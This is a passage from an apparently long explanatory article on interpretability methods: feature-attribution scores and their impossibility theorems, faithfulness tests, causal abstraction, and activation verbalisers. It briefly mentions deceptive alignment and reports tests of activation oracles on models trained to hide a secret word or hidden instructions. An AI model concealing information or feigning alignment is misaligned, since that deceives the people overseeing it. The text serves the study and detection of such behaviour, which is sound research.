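the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and everything else stays the same. A token cannot change slightly, but a language model converts each token into a list of numbers before its first layer. Researchers take the gradient for each of those numbers and combine the results into one score per token. The gradient needs no baseline, but it describes only tiny changes. If a model is already certain of its answer, every score may be close to zero.

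Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. Suppose we start from the baseline and restore the features one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in output at the moment we restore it:

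φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so for long inputs researchers estimate the average from a sample of orders.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete, meaning their scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). The baseline x′ therefore determines the total divided among the features.

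### Equal scores for different functions

The functions f = x₁x₂ and g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 both output 1 for the input (1,1) and 0 for the baseline (0,0).

For integrated gradients, the points on the line between baseline and input are (α, α), with α between 0 and 1. The gradient of f with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α on this line and so averages 0.5. The gradient of g with respect to x₁ is 0.5 everywhere. For Shapley values, restoring x₁ first changes f by f(1,0) − f(0,0) = 0, and restoring it second changes f by f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 1, so the average is also 0.5. In g, restoring x₁ adds 0.5 in either order. The two inputs are interchangeable, so x₂ has the same scores.

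| | f = x₁x₂ | g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Gradient at (1,1) | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Output if x₁ becomes 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the inputs were an applicant's two qualifications, losing one would take away her whole score under f but only half of it under g. The integrated gradients and Shapley values would not show her which loss to expect. The plain gradient does distinguish the functions, and it also predicts how far each score would fall, but only because both functions are linear in x₁.

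Shapley values computed this way depend only on a model's outputs, so they must be identical for the flag, counting and lookup machines. Suppose the output is 1 when the number of ones is odd, the input is 110 and the baseline is 000. Restoring the first bit raises the output from 0 to 1 if the second bit is still 0, and lowers it from 1 to 0 if the second bit is already 1. These effects average to zero, so the first bit scores zero, and so does the second by the same reasoning. The third bit scores zero because it already equals its baseline value. All three bits therefore score zero, even though flipping any one of them would change the output.

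Some researchers see it as a strength when an attribution method gives the same scores to models with the same outputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, lists this property, called implementation invariance, among the standard axioms. A method that satisfies it cannot be used to tell which of several procedures produced an output, so its scores can support behavioural faithfulness at most.

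### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that pairs like f and g exist for every method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the most popular way of applying Shapley values to models, have both properties.

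A model with one feature shows why. Completeness fixes that feature's score at f(x) − f(x′), whatever the function's shape between the baseline x′ and the input x. With baseline 0 and input 1, the functions x and 4x − 3x² both give the feature a score of 1. But at x = 1 their slopes are 1 and −2, so a small increase in x raises the first output and lowers the second. By the general theorem, for any score for a feature and any behaviour of the model within a chosen distance of the feature's present value, some model has both.

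The proof makes two main assumptions. The first is that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of values the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in the chosen way inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not, and users can tell from a linear model's scores how its output will change.

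Suppose a user wants to infer from a feature's score whether raising the feature would raise the output. The theorem implies that her chance of answering correctly when it would and her chance when it would not, each taken for the model on which she does worst, add up to at most 1. She could do as well by tossing a coin. The same limit applies to inferring whether the output depends on the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the theorem's requirements, and the theorem limits what anyone can infer from their scores. Sarpong and Commey describe the result differently, as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

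A worst-case result might not matter for the networks people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied individual features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, plain gradients and LIME, which fits a linear model to outputs near the input, sometimes did much better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing. These networks were small and none processed language, but they were trained in the ordinary way, not constructed to make the methods fail.

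Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model on altered inputs. Suppose we want to know whether changing a feature by up to δ affects an output that is currently 0. We assume that any effect reaches at least ε somewhere in that range, and that the output changes by at most L for each unit of the feature. They give a test with n random trials that never raises a false alarm and detects an effect with probability

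1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials would detect an effect with probability 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 trials to raise the probability of detection above 90%.

### A narrower question

Defenders of attributions can reply that the theorems only show the scores failing at a task for which nobody should use them. The basis for this reply predates the theorems. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) interprets Shapley values as explaining a prediction in contrast to chosen reference inputs. On this view, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 correctly divide the difference between f(1,1) and f(0,0), and imply nothing about f(0,1).

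Merrick and Taly show how much the choice of reference matters with an imaginary removals company whose model recommends every male applicant and nobody else. Of the applicants, 90% are men, and everyone who is good at lifting is a man. For a man who lifts well, SHAP as originally defined gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting, although the model ignores lifting. It does so because it fills in a missing feature from applicants who share the known ones, and knowing that someone lifts well implies that he is male. A version that fills in the missing feature from the whole pool gives 0.10 and 0. If every combination of features is equally likely, the scores become 0.50 and 0.

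In the first two versions, the scores add up to 0.10, the difference between this applicant's output of 1 and the average output of 0.9. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects that an average can be a strange baseline for a case, because there may be no case with that output. This model outputs only 0 or 1, so no applicant could receive 0.9.

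The reply is right about what the scores mean. A user who wants to know what would happen if x₁ alone were 0 can choose (0,1) as the baseline. Completeness then gives x₁ a score of 1 for f and 0.5 for g, which is how far each output would fall. The theorems do not apply, because the baseline is now the input she is asking about. But she gets this answer by running the model on one altered input, as Bilodeau and colleagues advise, so the attribution adds nothing.

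The narrower reading also rules out common uses of the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. That inference is unsafe because, in the parity machines, every bit of 110 scores zero.

### Deletion, retraining and randomisation

Researchers usually test attributions on a particular model instead of relying on their mathematical properties. In a deletion test, they remove the highest-scoring features first and observe how quickly the output changes. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which tests attributions on models that process both images and text, ranks the tokens by the size of their scores and divides them into at most 20 groups. It removes one group at a time and runs the model after each step. The insertion test starts with everything removed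 and restores the groups in the same order. If the scores are good, the output should fall quickly under deletion and recover quickly under insertion.

Two shorter versions remove features only once. Comprehensiveness is how much the output falls when the top-scoring features are removed, and it should be large. Sufficiency is how much the output falls when only those features are kept, and it should be small.

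All of these compare scores with outputs, not with internal states, and they can give conflicting results for the same scores. Under deletion, the output of f goes from 1 to 0 to 0, and the output of g goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0. The area under the curve is 0.25 for f and 0.5 for g. A smaller area is better, so the scores look more faithful to f. Under insertion, the areas are again 0.25 for f and 0.5 for g, but a larger area is better, so the scores look more faithful to g.

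Deletion also produces inputs unlike the model's training data. If someone blanks out ten words of a film review, the output may change because the text is broken, not because those words mattered. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, treats this as a fundamental weakness of such tests. It describes a deliberately wrong attribution, Fake-CAM, that outperformed the best image methods on existing metrics. One remedy is to train the model on altered inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness to require both that scores predict the effects of interventions and that the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way. A model often trained on text with masked words could meet this second condition, but someone who wants to explain an existing model usually cannot retrain it.

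Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed another remedy in 2019. They remove the highest-scoring features from every training example, train a new model on what is left, and measure how much accuracy falls. The new model is trained on inputs with gaps, so the gaps no longer distort its predictions, but it may rely on different features from the original model. Suppose negative reviews always contain both "awful" and "refund", and the original model uses only "awful". A correct attribution would select "awful", but the retrained model could learn to use "refund" and lose no accuracy. The test therefore measures whether the selected features contain information that the rest of the data lacks, not whether the original model used them.

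In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested attributions by altering the model instead. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones and compared the attributions before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so scores that explain the trained network should change. According to the survey, many gradient-based techniques produced images that were insensitive both to this change and to scrambling the training data.

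Randomisation is the only one of these tests that changes the model's internals, but it does not compare the scores with any internal state. It can expose a method that mostly highlights edges in the picture. Passing the test shows little, because any formula that includes the weights will give different scores when the weights change. A failure is not quite conclusive, since the way an image network's layers are connected may make it respond strongly to edges even without training.

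*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) applies similar logic to text. It examines attributions for a model that should not have learned to associate any class with particular words or positions. If a method still favours certain words, or the beginning of a sentence, the preference probably comes from the method.

Because these tests differ so much, a method's ranking depends on which test researchers use. The survey finds that deletion, insertion and retraining rank image methods differently. The methods also give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two such explanations was below 0.5.

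### Results on language models

An attribution method can do well on a faithfulness metric just by keeping more of the text. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) examined a test for language models that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, so a method with generally high scores keeps more words. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average and integrated gradients about 18. Random scores achieved 0.132 on the test's version of sufficiency, where higher is better, compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients, and none of the six established methods in the comparison beat random scores.

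Huang and Chan corrected this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method kept the same share of words. They compared eight methods, including one of their own, with random scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using five datasets. All eight now beat random scores on average for sufficiency. For comprehensiveness, a different three of the eight did no better than random on each model. Most methods had an advantage only when the test kept more than about half the words. Huang and Chan do not know whether this is because the models need context or because the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

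A method's performance also depends on where the relevant information is in the input. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) masked tokens in inputs to Llama-3.1-8B. Multiplying each gradient by its input gave a faithfulness score of 29.15 on reading questions, where the answer is in a single passage, but only 1.69 on film reviews, where sentiment is spread over many words. The paper reports that its own new method keeps a large lead on the reviews. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its new gradient-based scores beat established ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Different tests favour different methods, so a lead that a method's inventors report on one kind of test is weak evidence that the method is more faithful in general.

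Attributions look better when the aim is only to find something in the input that changes the answer. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) collected 60 cases in which a language model produced a wrong token. It masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the model no longer ranked the wrong token first. Two methods that pass the output's score backwards through the layers by fixed rules succeeded in every case, masking an average of 1.7 and 2.0 tokens. The plain gradient failed in some cases. A developer could use such scores to decide which words to investigate, but a model that no longer ranks the wrong token first may still not give the right one.

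Another way to test attribution scores is to compare them with a known answer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject, and labels the words that should receive credit. This avoids damaging the input, but the known answer comes from grammar rather than from the model's computation. A model might choose the right verb form by matching it to the nearest noun, and an accurate attribution would then get a low mark.

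Researchers can also score a model's internal features instead of its input tokens, then change those features to see whether the scores were right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted. In the linear version of the experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients moderately predicted the size of the effect of steering a feature (rank correlation 0.256), but not its direction (−0.054). The weights of a simple probe predicted the direction much better (0.410).

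## Testing an explanation against the model's mechanism

Researchers can change a model's internal features to test importance scores as well as explanations of the steps by which the model reaches an answer. For the latter, they change the model's state at one of those steps and see whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts. To do this they need a rule for translating activations into the terms of the explanation, and much of the debate about such tests is over how complicated that rule may be.

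### Why the steps matter

Two models that agree on every input tested so far may disagree on the next one if they reach their answers in different ways. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. The translation is acceptable, because Spanish requires a gender and the English doesn't specify one, but it doesn't show why the model chose the masculine. Suppose that every doctor in the training data was a man and every man was a doctor, and that researchers have found a neuron that makes the output masculine. On that data, the neuron could equally well be responding to doctors or to men, but only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Testing the neuron on a sentence about a male nurse would distinguish the two explanations.

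A tester could also try such sentences without knowing about the neuron, but would have to think of the difference first. Lee and colleagues describe this difficulty in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Popular datasets for the task contained shortcuts that let a model answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences. Researchers often discover such flaws by chance or intuition. Neha Srikanth and Rachel Rudinger later found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily use the shortcuts, so neither high accuracy nor the existence of a shortcut was enough to establish how well the models reasoned.

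The problem is worse if a model behaves differently during testing. Barez and colleagues doubt that safety measures based on behaviour can address deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not.

In 2011, the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver responded to a similar concern about neuroscience by proposing a requirement for explanatory models. They argued that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to components, activities or properties of the mechanism that produces it, and the dependencies between those variables correspond to causal relations in that mechanism. In their view, a formula that fits the data without this mapping may predict the phenomenon but does not explain it.

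Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their case for explanatory faithfulness on how neural networks generalise. They compare a model known only by its outputs to an oracle, whose answers people can trust only because of its record. Researchers want to understand how a model handles inputs it has never seen. A model can handle such inputs only by using regularities in its training data, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that structure forms inside the model as it learns these regularities. They conclude that the computations leading from an input to an output already amount to an explanation of the output, which they call the ur-explanation. An interpretation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation.

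Their argument gives interpreters something to be right or wrong about, but does not guarantee that people can find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that some models memorise answers or rely on faulty rules, and they only conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise.

Lee and colleagues ask that claims about a model's workings be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, against these standards and find that none clearly meets all three. In one example, a sparse autoencoder trained on a model's activations for chat conversations had a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. The two readings of the translator's neuron show why claims should be predictive as well as reproducible. Both readings could be reproducible on data like the training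 data, so deciding between them requires new sentences on which their predictions differ.

### Swapping states between two runs

Causal abstraction is a formal account of what it means for a system to carry out an algorithm. The algorithm is a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. A map τ translates the states of the system into values of those variables, and a second map ω translates interventions on the system into interventions on the algorithm. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it, the algorithm H matches the system L if

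τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i in a chosen set. Run stands for the values that all the variables take when the computation finishes. Changing the system and then translating the result must give the same values as making the translated change in the algorithm and running that.

The usual change is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. The researcher runs the system on a source input and records a state, then runs it on a base input, replaces the corresponding state with the recorded one and lets the computation continue. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the system's output matches the algorithm's.

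We can use this to test whether the counting machine "tracks whether the ones so far are odd". The base input is 110. For each row of the table, we take the count after two bits of a source string and put it into the run on 110 just before the third bit.

| Source | Count after two bits | State in the odd/even reading | Predicted answer on 110 | Machine's answer on 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | even | even | even |
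| 100 | 1 | odd | odd | odd |
| 110 (no change) | 2 | even | even | even |

The count of 1 changes the answer from even to odd, because the third bit is 0. The count of 0 differs from the original 2, but the answer stays even, again as the reading predicts. Eight base strings and eight sources give 64 swaps, and the reading predicts their results with 100% accuracy.

An observer could decode from the count whether there has been at least one 1 so far, but the reading that the machine uses only this fact about the first two bits fails the test. If that reading were right, taking the count after two bits of 100 and swapping it into the run on 110 would not change the answer, since both strings have had a 1 by then. The answer does change, so the machine must use something else about those bits. The lookup machine can't be scored, because it has no state after two bits to swap.

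The odd/even reading passes because the map translates counts of 0 and 2 as "even" and 1 as "odd". Any correspondence between an explanation and a mechanism depends on a map, even if the map only pairs each value with an identical one, so a reading can match a mechanism without copying it.

Geiger and colleagues give an example with a small neural network that takes four bits as input. The algorithm proposed to explain it checks whether the first two bits are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two results agree. In the network, one unit computes the first bit minus the second and another computes the second minus the first, with negative results replaced by 0. The pair of units is (1, 0) or (0, 1) if the bits differ and (0, 0) if they are equal, so the map from the network to the algorithm translates two identical values as "equal". The algorithm is an exact abstraction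 of the network, even though it leaves out which bit is larger, which the units also record, and has no counterpart to a whole later layer.

The accuracy score, which checks only the outputs of the swaps, is a weaker test than the definition. On the flag machine, the reading "it keeps a count" again scores 100%, because swapping flags gives the same outputs as swapping counts in the imagined algorithm. But the reading fails the definition, which requires that the map be able to produce every value of each variable. After two bits the count can be 0, 1 or 2, and a flag with only two settings can't be mapped to all three.

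### When the map does the computing

Philosophers faced this difficulty long before anyone raised it about language models. Early accounts held that a physical system runs a program if some mapping matches the system's states to the program's states and preserves the transitions between them. Critics objected, in what are now called triviality arguments, that with enough freedom in choosing the mapping, almost any object would count as running almost any program. Geiger and colleagues cite Chalmers's answer, which requires the system to have distinct parts whose causal relations mirror those in the program.

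In another of their examples, the map supplies a step missing from the circuit. This is a different circuit for the same four-bit task, with two inner parts. D₁ records whether the first two bits are equal. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four bits, and the output copies D₂. No part records whether the last two bits are equal, but an observer can work this out because they are equal exactly when D₁ and D₂ have the same value. If we re-express the pair (D₁, D₂) as (D₁, whether D₁ = D₂), the circuit translates exactly into the step-by-step algorithm.

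Suppose the base input is 0000, so both parts are 1 and the answer is "yes". We swap in the result for the first two bits of 1000, which differ. The step-by-step algorithm now has one unequal pair and one equal pair, so it predicts "no". To make the swap in the circuit, we set D₁ to 0. The last two bits are supposed to remain equal, so D₂ must also become 0. The output copies D₂, so it becomes "no", as predicted. Changing D₁ alone would not have changed the output. The swap succeeded because translating the new values back into the circuit rewrote its stored answer.

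Researchers need maps of this kind for real networks because a network often spreads one piece of information over many units. Distributed alignment search learns a reversible map φ that turns an activation h into a new list of numbers of the same length. The researcher replaces some of those numbers with the corresponding numbers from a source input, applies φ in reverse, and lets the network continue. Training adjusts φ so that the network's outputs after these swaps match the algorithm's predictions. Most studies allow only linear maps, typically rotations, because they assume that networks encode concepts along directions in their activations.

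Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires that restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without it any algorithm can be matched to any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
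- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The circuit with D₁ and D₂ suggests why the result holds. If an activation preserves the whole input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's variables from it. After the swap, the map can translate the new values back into whichever activation produces the output that the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

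A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that training would find them, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. One experiment used a version of the equality task in which each of the four items was a list of four numbers. Their three-layer network solved the task almost perfectly. With linear maps, the accuracy of the step-by-step algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the intermediate results were no longer available there in a simple form. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. They then applied the most complex map to an untrained network with random weights, and accuracy was still over 80%. One of the three algorithms they tested stayed at around 50% with every map, but further experiments suggested that this was because the nonlinear map wasn't powerful enough to fit it.

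The other main experiment used Pythia language models and the task of naming the recipient when one of two people gives the other something. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the models with 160 and 410 million weights learned the task. Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm to untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. They also worked, though less well, on the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these results, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The results are in one way more damaging than the theorem, because a model that cannot identify the recipient plainly does not carry out an algorithm for doing so.

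Researchers therefore face what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss information that a network encodes non-linearly, and there is evidence that some networks encode information this way. But if researchers allow arbitrary maps, they learn nothing about the network from a perfect score.

### Many explanations of one network

Several explanations can remain viable even when a network computes a simple function. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list all or nearly all candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

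They tested two common strategies. One first looks for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then interprets its units as logic gates. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. A gate counted as a valid interpretation of a unit if its values were consistent with the unit's activations and with the gates already assigned to the units feeding into it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

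The number is large partly because a unit's activation can often be divided into "off" and "on" in more than one place. Suppose a unit adds the two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we translate only 0 as "off", the unit is an OR gate, which is on when at least one input is 1. If we translate both 0 and 1 as "off", it is an AND gate, which is on only when both inputs are 1. Each choice limits how we can interpret later units, but many combinations remain.

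The other strategy starts with an algorithm and uses interchange interventions to look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR that use different intermediate steps. Both matched the network with 100% accuracy. Across the two algorithms, they found 159 perfect mappings onto the network's units, not counting those included in a broader mapping.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the strategy that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. If anything, these counts are too low, because the search covered only the smaller circuits.

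Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, so richer tasks may leave fewer possibilities. But in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone still contained 3,209 valid circuits. The full network must therefore have either no valid circuit or at least that many.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same aim and simplify in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A difference in location need not be a conflict, since one network can contain parallel copies of the same algorithm, as with the Pizza algorithm. Different algorithms for the same network are harder to reconcile. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a model has only one ur-explanation, and these experiments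 don't refute them, since each network still performs one definite series of operations. The experiments do show that the usual tests don't identify which simplified description of those operations is right.

One response is that uniqueness doesn't matter. Physicists can describe the same motion using either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Similarly, an engineer who wants to control a model could use any explanation that lets her reliably predict the effect of each change. Méloux and colleagues cite an exchange about distributed alignment search that turned on whether this is enough. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap can activate a dormant pathway, one the model doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent the model's mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that the resulting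 explanation still allowed people to predict and manipulate the model.

That reply is enough for an engineer who stays within the conditions she has tested. It is less help in predicting what the model will do elsewhere, because two explanations that agree on every swap so far can disagree on the next input. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they see no good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one more unit.

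### Restricting the map

Requiring the map to be linear rules out the most extreme cases. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, a nonlinear map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, even before the model had learned anything. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as evidence that the model encodes the relevant variable linearly, but admit that they cannot justify the inference formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model, so the map may itself have learned part of the task.

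A later paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), shows that linear maps can also find variables that the model doesn't use. Its example is a hypothetical language model that matches verbs to singular or plural subjects, with an added neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but feeds into nothing. Suppose the neuron's value is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the model also has a direction for grammatical number, which it does use, with value −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The gender and number values are then (−2, −1) for "The man next to the counter" and (2, −1) for "The woman next to the counter".

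Suppose the map instead picks out the direction halfway between these two, and we swap the part of the activation that lies along it. Putting the woman's value into the man's sentence adds 2 to both coordinates and gives (0, 1). The value along the number direction is now positive, so the model continues with "are". The swap has turned a difference in gender into a change in number, so the subject's gender seems to control the verb even though the neuron that carries gender has no effect on anything.

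In this imagined case, an experimenter could detect the mistake by changing only the gender neuron and seeing that the verb stayed the same. Trained networks don't have such neatly separated neurons, but they often have directions that distinguish inputs by a property irrelevant to the output. *Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search combined unrelated directions in this way on two real tasks, grammatical agreement and adding two-digit numbers, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

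Tests on new inputs are another safeguard. In the task about givers and recipients, nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in training. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* concludes that generalisation should help to separate a real understanding of a network from memorised patterns. But the new inputs have to be different in a relevant way. The maps for untrained networks had passed on held-out examples because those examples resembled the ones used to fit them. An untrained copy of the model is also a useful control, as with the Othello probes. If the algorithm fits the copy equally well, its fit to the trained model is no evidence of what the model has learned.

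*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three further ways to make contrived maps harder to find. Researchers can require each variable to correspond to a separate set of parts, penalise maps that ignore real causal influences, and change several variables at once to reveal interactions that single swaps miss. According to the paper, these measures reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. They also don't determine which of the algorithms that pass is the best explanation, since that depends on factors such as simplicity and the appropriate level of detail.

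### Which evidence supports which claim

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to claim no more than their tests support, rather than asking for a better test. They use a hierarchy by the computer scientist Judea Pearl that separates questions about correlation, the effects of changes, and what would have happened in a particular case. Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

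| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: activations at a layer predict refusal | One can decode refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing the layer changes how often the model refuses | Changes here affect refusal under the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new ways of evading refusals |
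| Counterfactual: on one prompt where the model complied, a particular change would have made it refuse | The change would have caused refusal in this case | The same change would work on other prompts |

Interchange interventions belong in the second row. High accuracy shows that the swaps have the predicted effects on the inputs tested. Calling the swapped state "the mechanism" also implies that the model needs it and that no other state would do, and high accuracy doesn't establish either claim. Suppose a model has two flags and refuses if either is on. Turning on the first flag is sufficient to cause refusal, but when both are on, turning off the first changes nothing, so the model doesn't need it. Joshi and colleagues recommend both adding a state to see whether the behaviour appears and removing it to see whether the behaviour stops.

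Even the right kind of experiment may not identify a single explanation. A magnetised iron filing and an ordinary one look and weigh the same, so you need a magnet to tell them apart. Similarly, researchers whose prompts always change sentiment and topic together cannot tell which of the two a feature represents. They can report that both explanations fit their results, and that prompts changing sentiment and topic separately would distinguish them.

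Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to see how often they go beyond the evidence. Readers could take the wording of roughly half the claims to mean something stronger than the method supports. This estimate depends on how one interprets common verbs. For example, Joshi and colleagues treat "encodes" as a word that can suggest a counterfactual claim, whereas some researchers use it only to mean that a probe can decode something. The paper presents the result as a sign of unsettled terminology, not as evidence that the findings are wrong.

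Researchers can test what a model would have done on a certain prompt if one activation had been different by running the prompt again with that activation changed. Joshi and colleagues think that counterfactual claims are largely impossible to verify without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for claims of this kind. Claims about concepts are harder to verify, such as what the model would have done if it had judged the request to be harmful. To test these, researchers need to know which activations correspond to that judgement, and the result is unreliable if they have the mapping wrong.

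Neel Nanda and colleagues propose a more practical standard, in which researchers choose measurable tasks that stand in for their real goals and judge methods by their performance on those tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the task but fail at the real goal. They cite probes that were built on sparse autoencoder features and stopped working when the inputs changed. They argue that the training data was not varied enough to determine which features would carry over to new inputs.

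## Turning activations into sentences

A probe or a causal test can find only what a researcher thought to look for. An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, so it can suggest explanations nobody had in mind. Its output is easy to read but hard to check, because one paragraph may contain a dozen claims about the text and the model's plans and beliefs.

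### Training on questions with known answers

One way to train a verbaliser is to ask it questions about activations when the answers are known. Alexander Pan and colleagues trained verbalisers this way. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built on that work in *Activation Oracles*, using a wider mix of questions to train verbalisers they call activation oracles.

Suppose the target, meaning the model under study, reads a message about a closed bridge. The researchers store an activation v from one of its layers and give the oracle a prompt containing a placeholder and the question "Is the bridge closed?" Near the start of the oracle's computation, they add v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

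h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. Training then adjusts the oracle's weights until it answers "yes".

The training set had about a million examples. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, such as what tone to take. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions adapted from classification tasks, or predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it received.

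Researchers usually want to know things about a model that are not in its input, so Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hide something. In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. On a task with hidden instructions, the gap was smaller, at 59% to 52%. When the comparison included methods that only prompt the model, the oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three of four tasks.

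Oracles often give wrong answers, and because they weren't trained to express uncertainty, they answer even when they have little information. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of the questions raised or lowered the oracles' scores by up to 10 points.

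### Rebuilding the activation from the words

The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, needs no questions or labelled answers. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation z, usually four or five short passages. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and produces a new list of numbers, AR(z). Training tries to minimise the loss

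‖h − AR(z)‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones.

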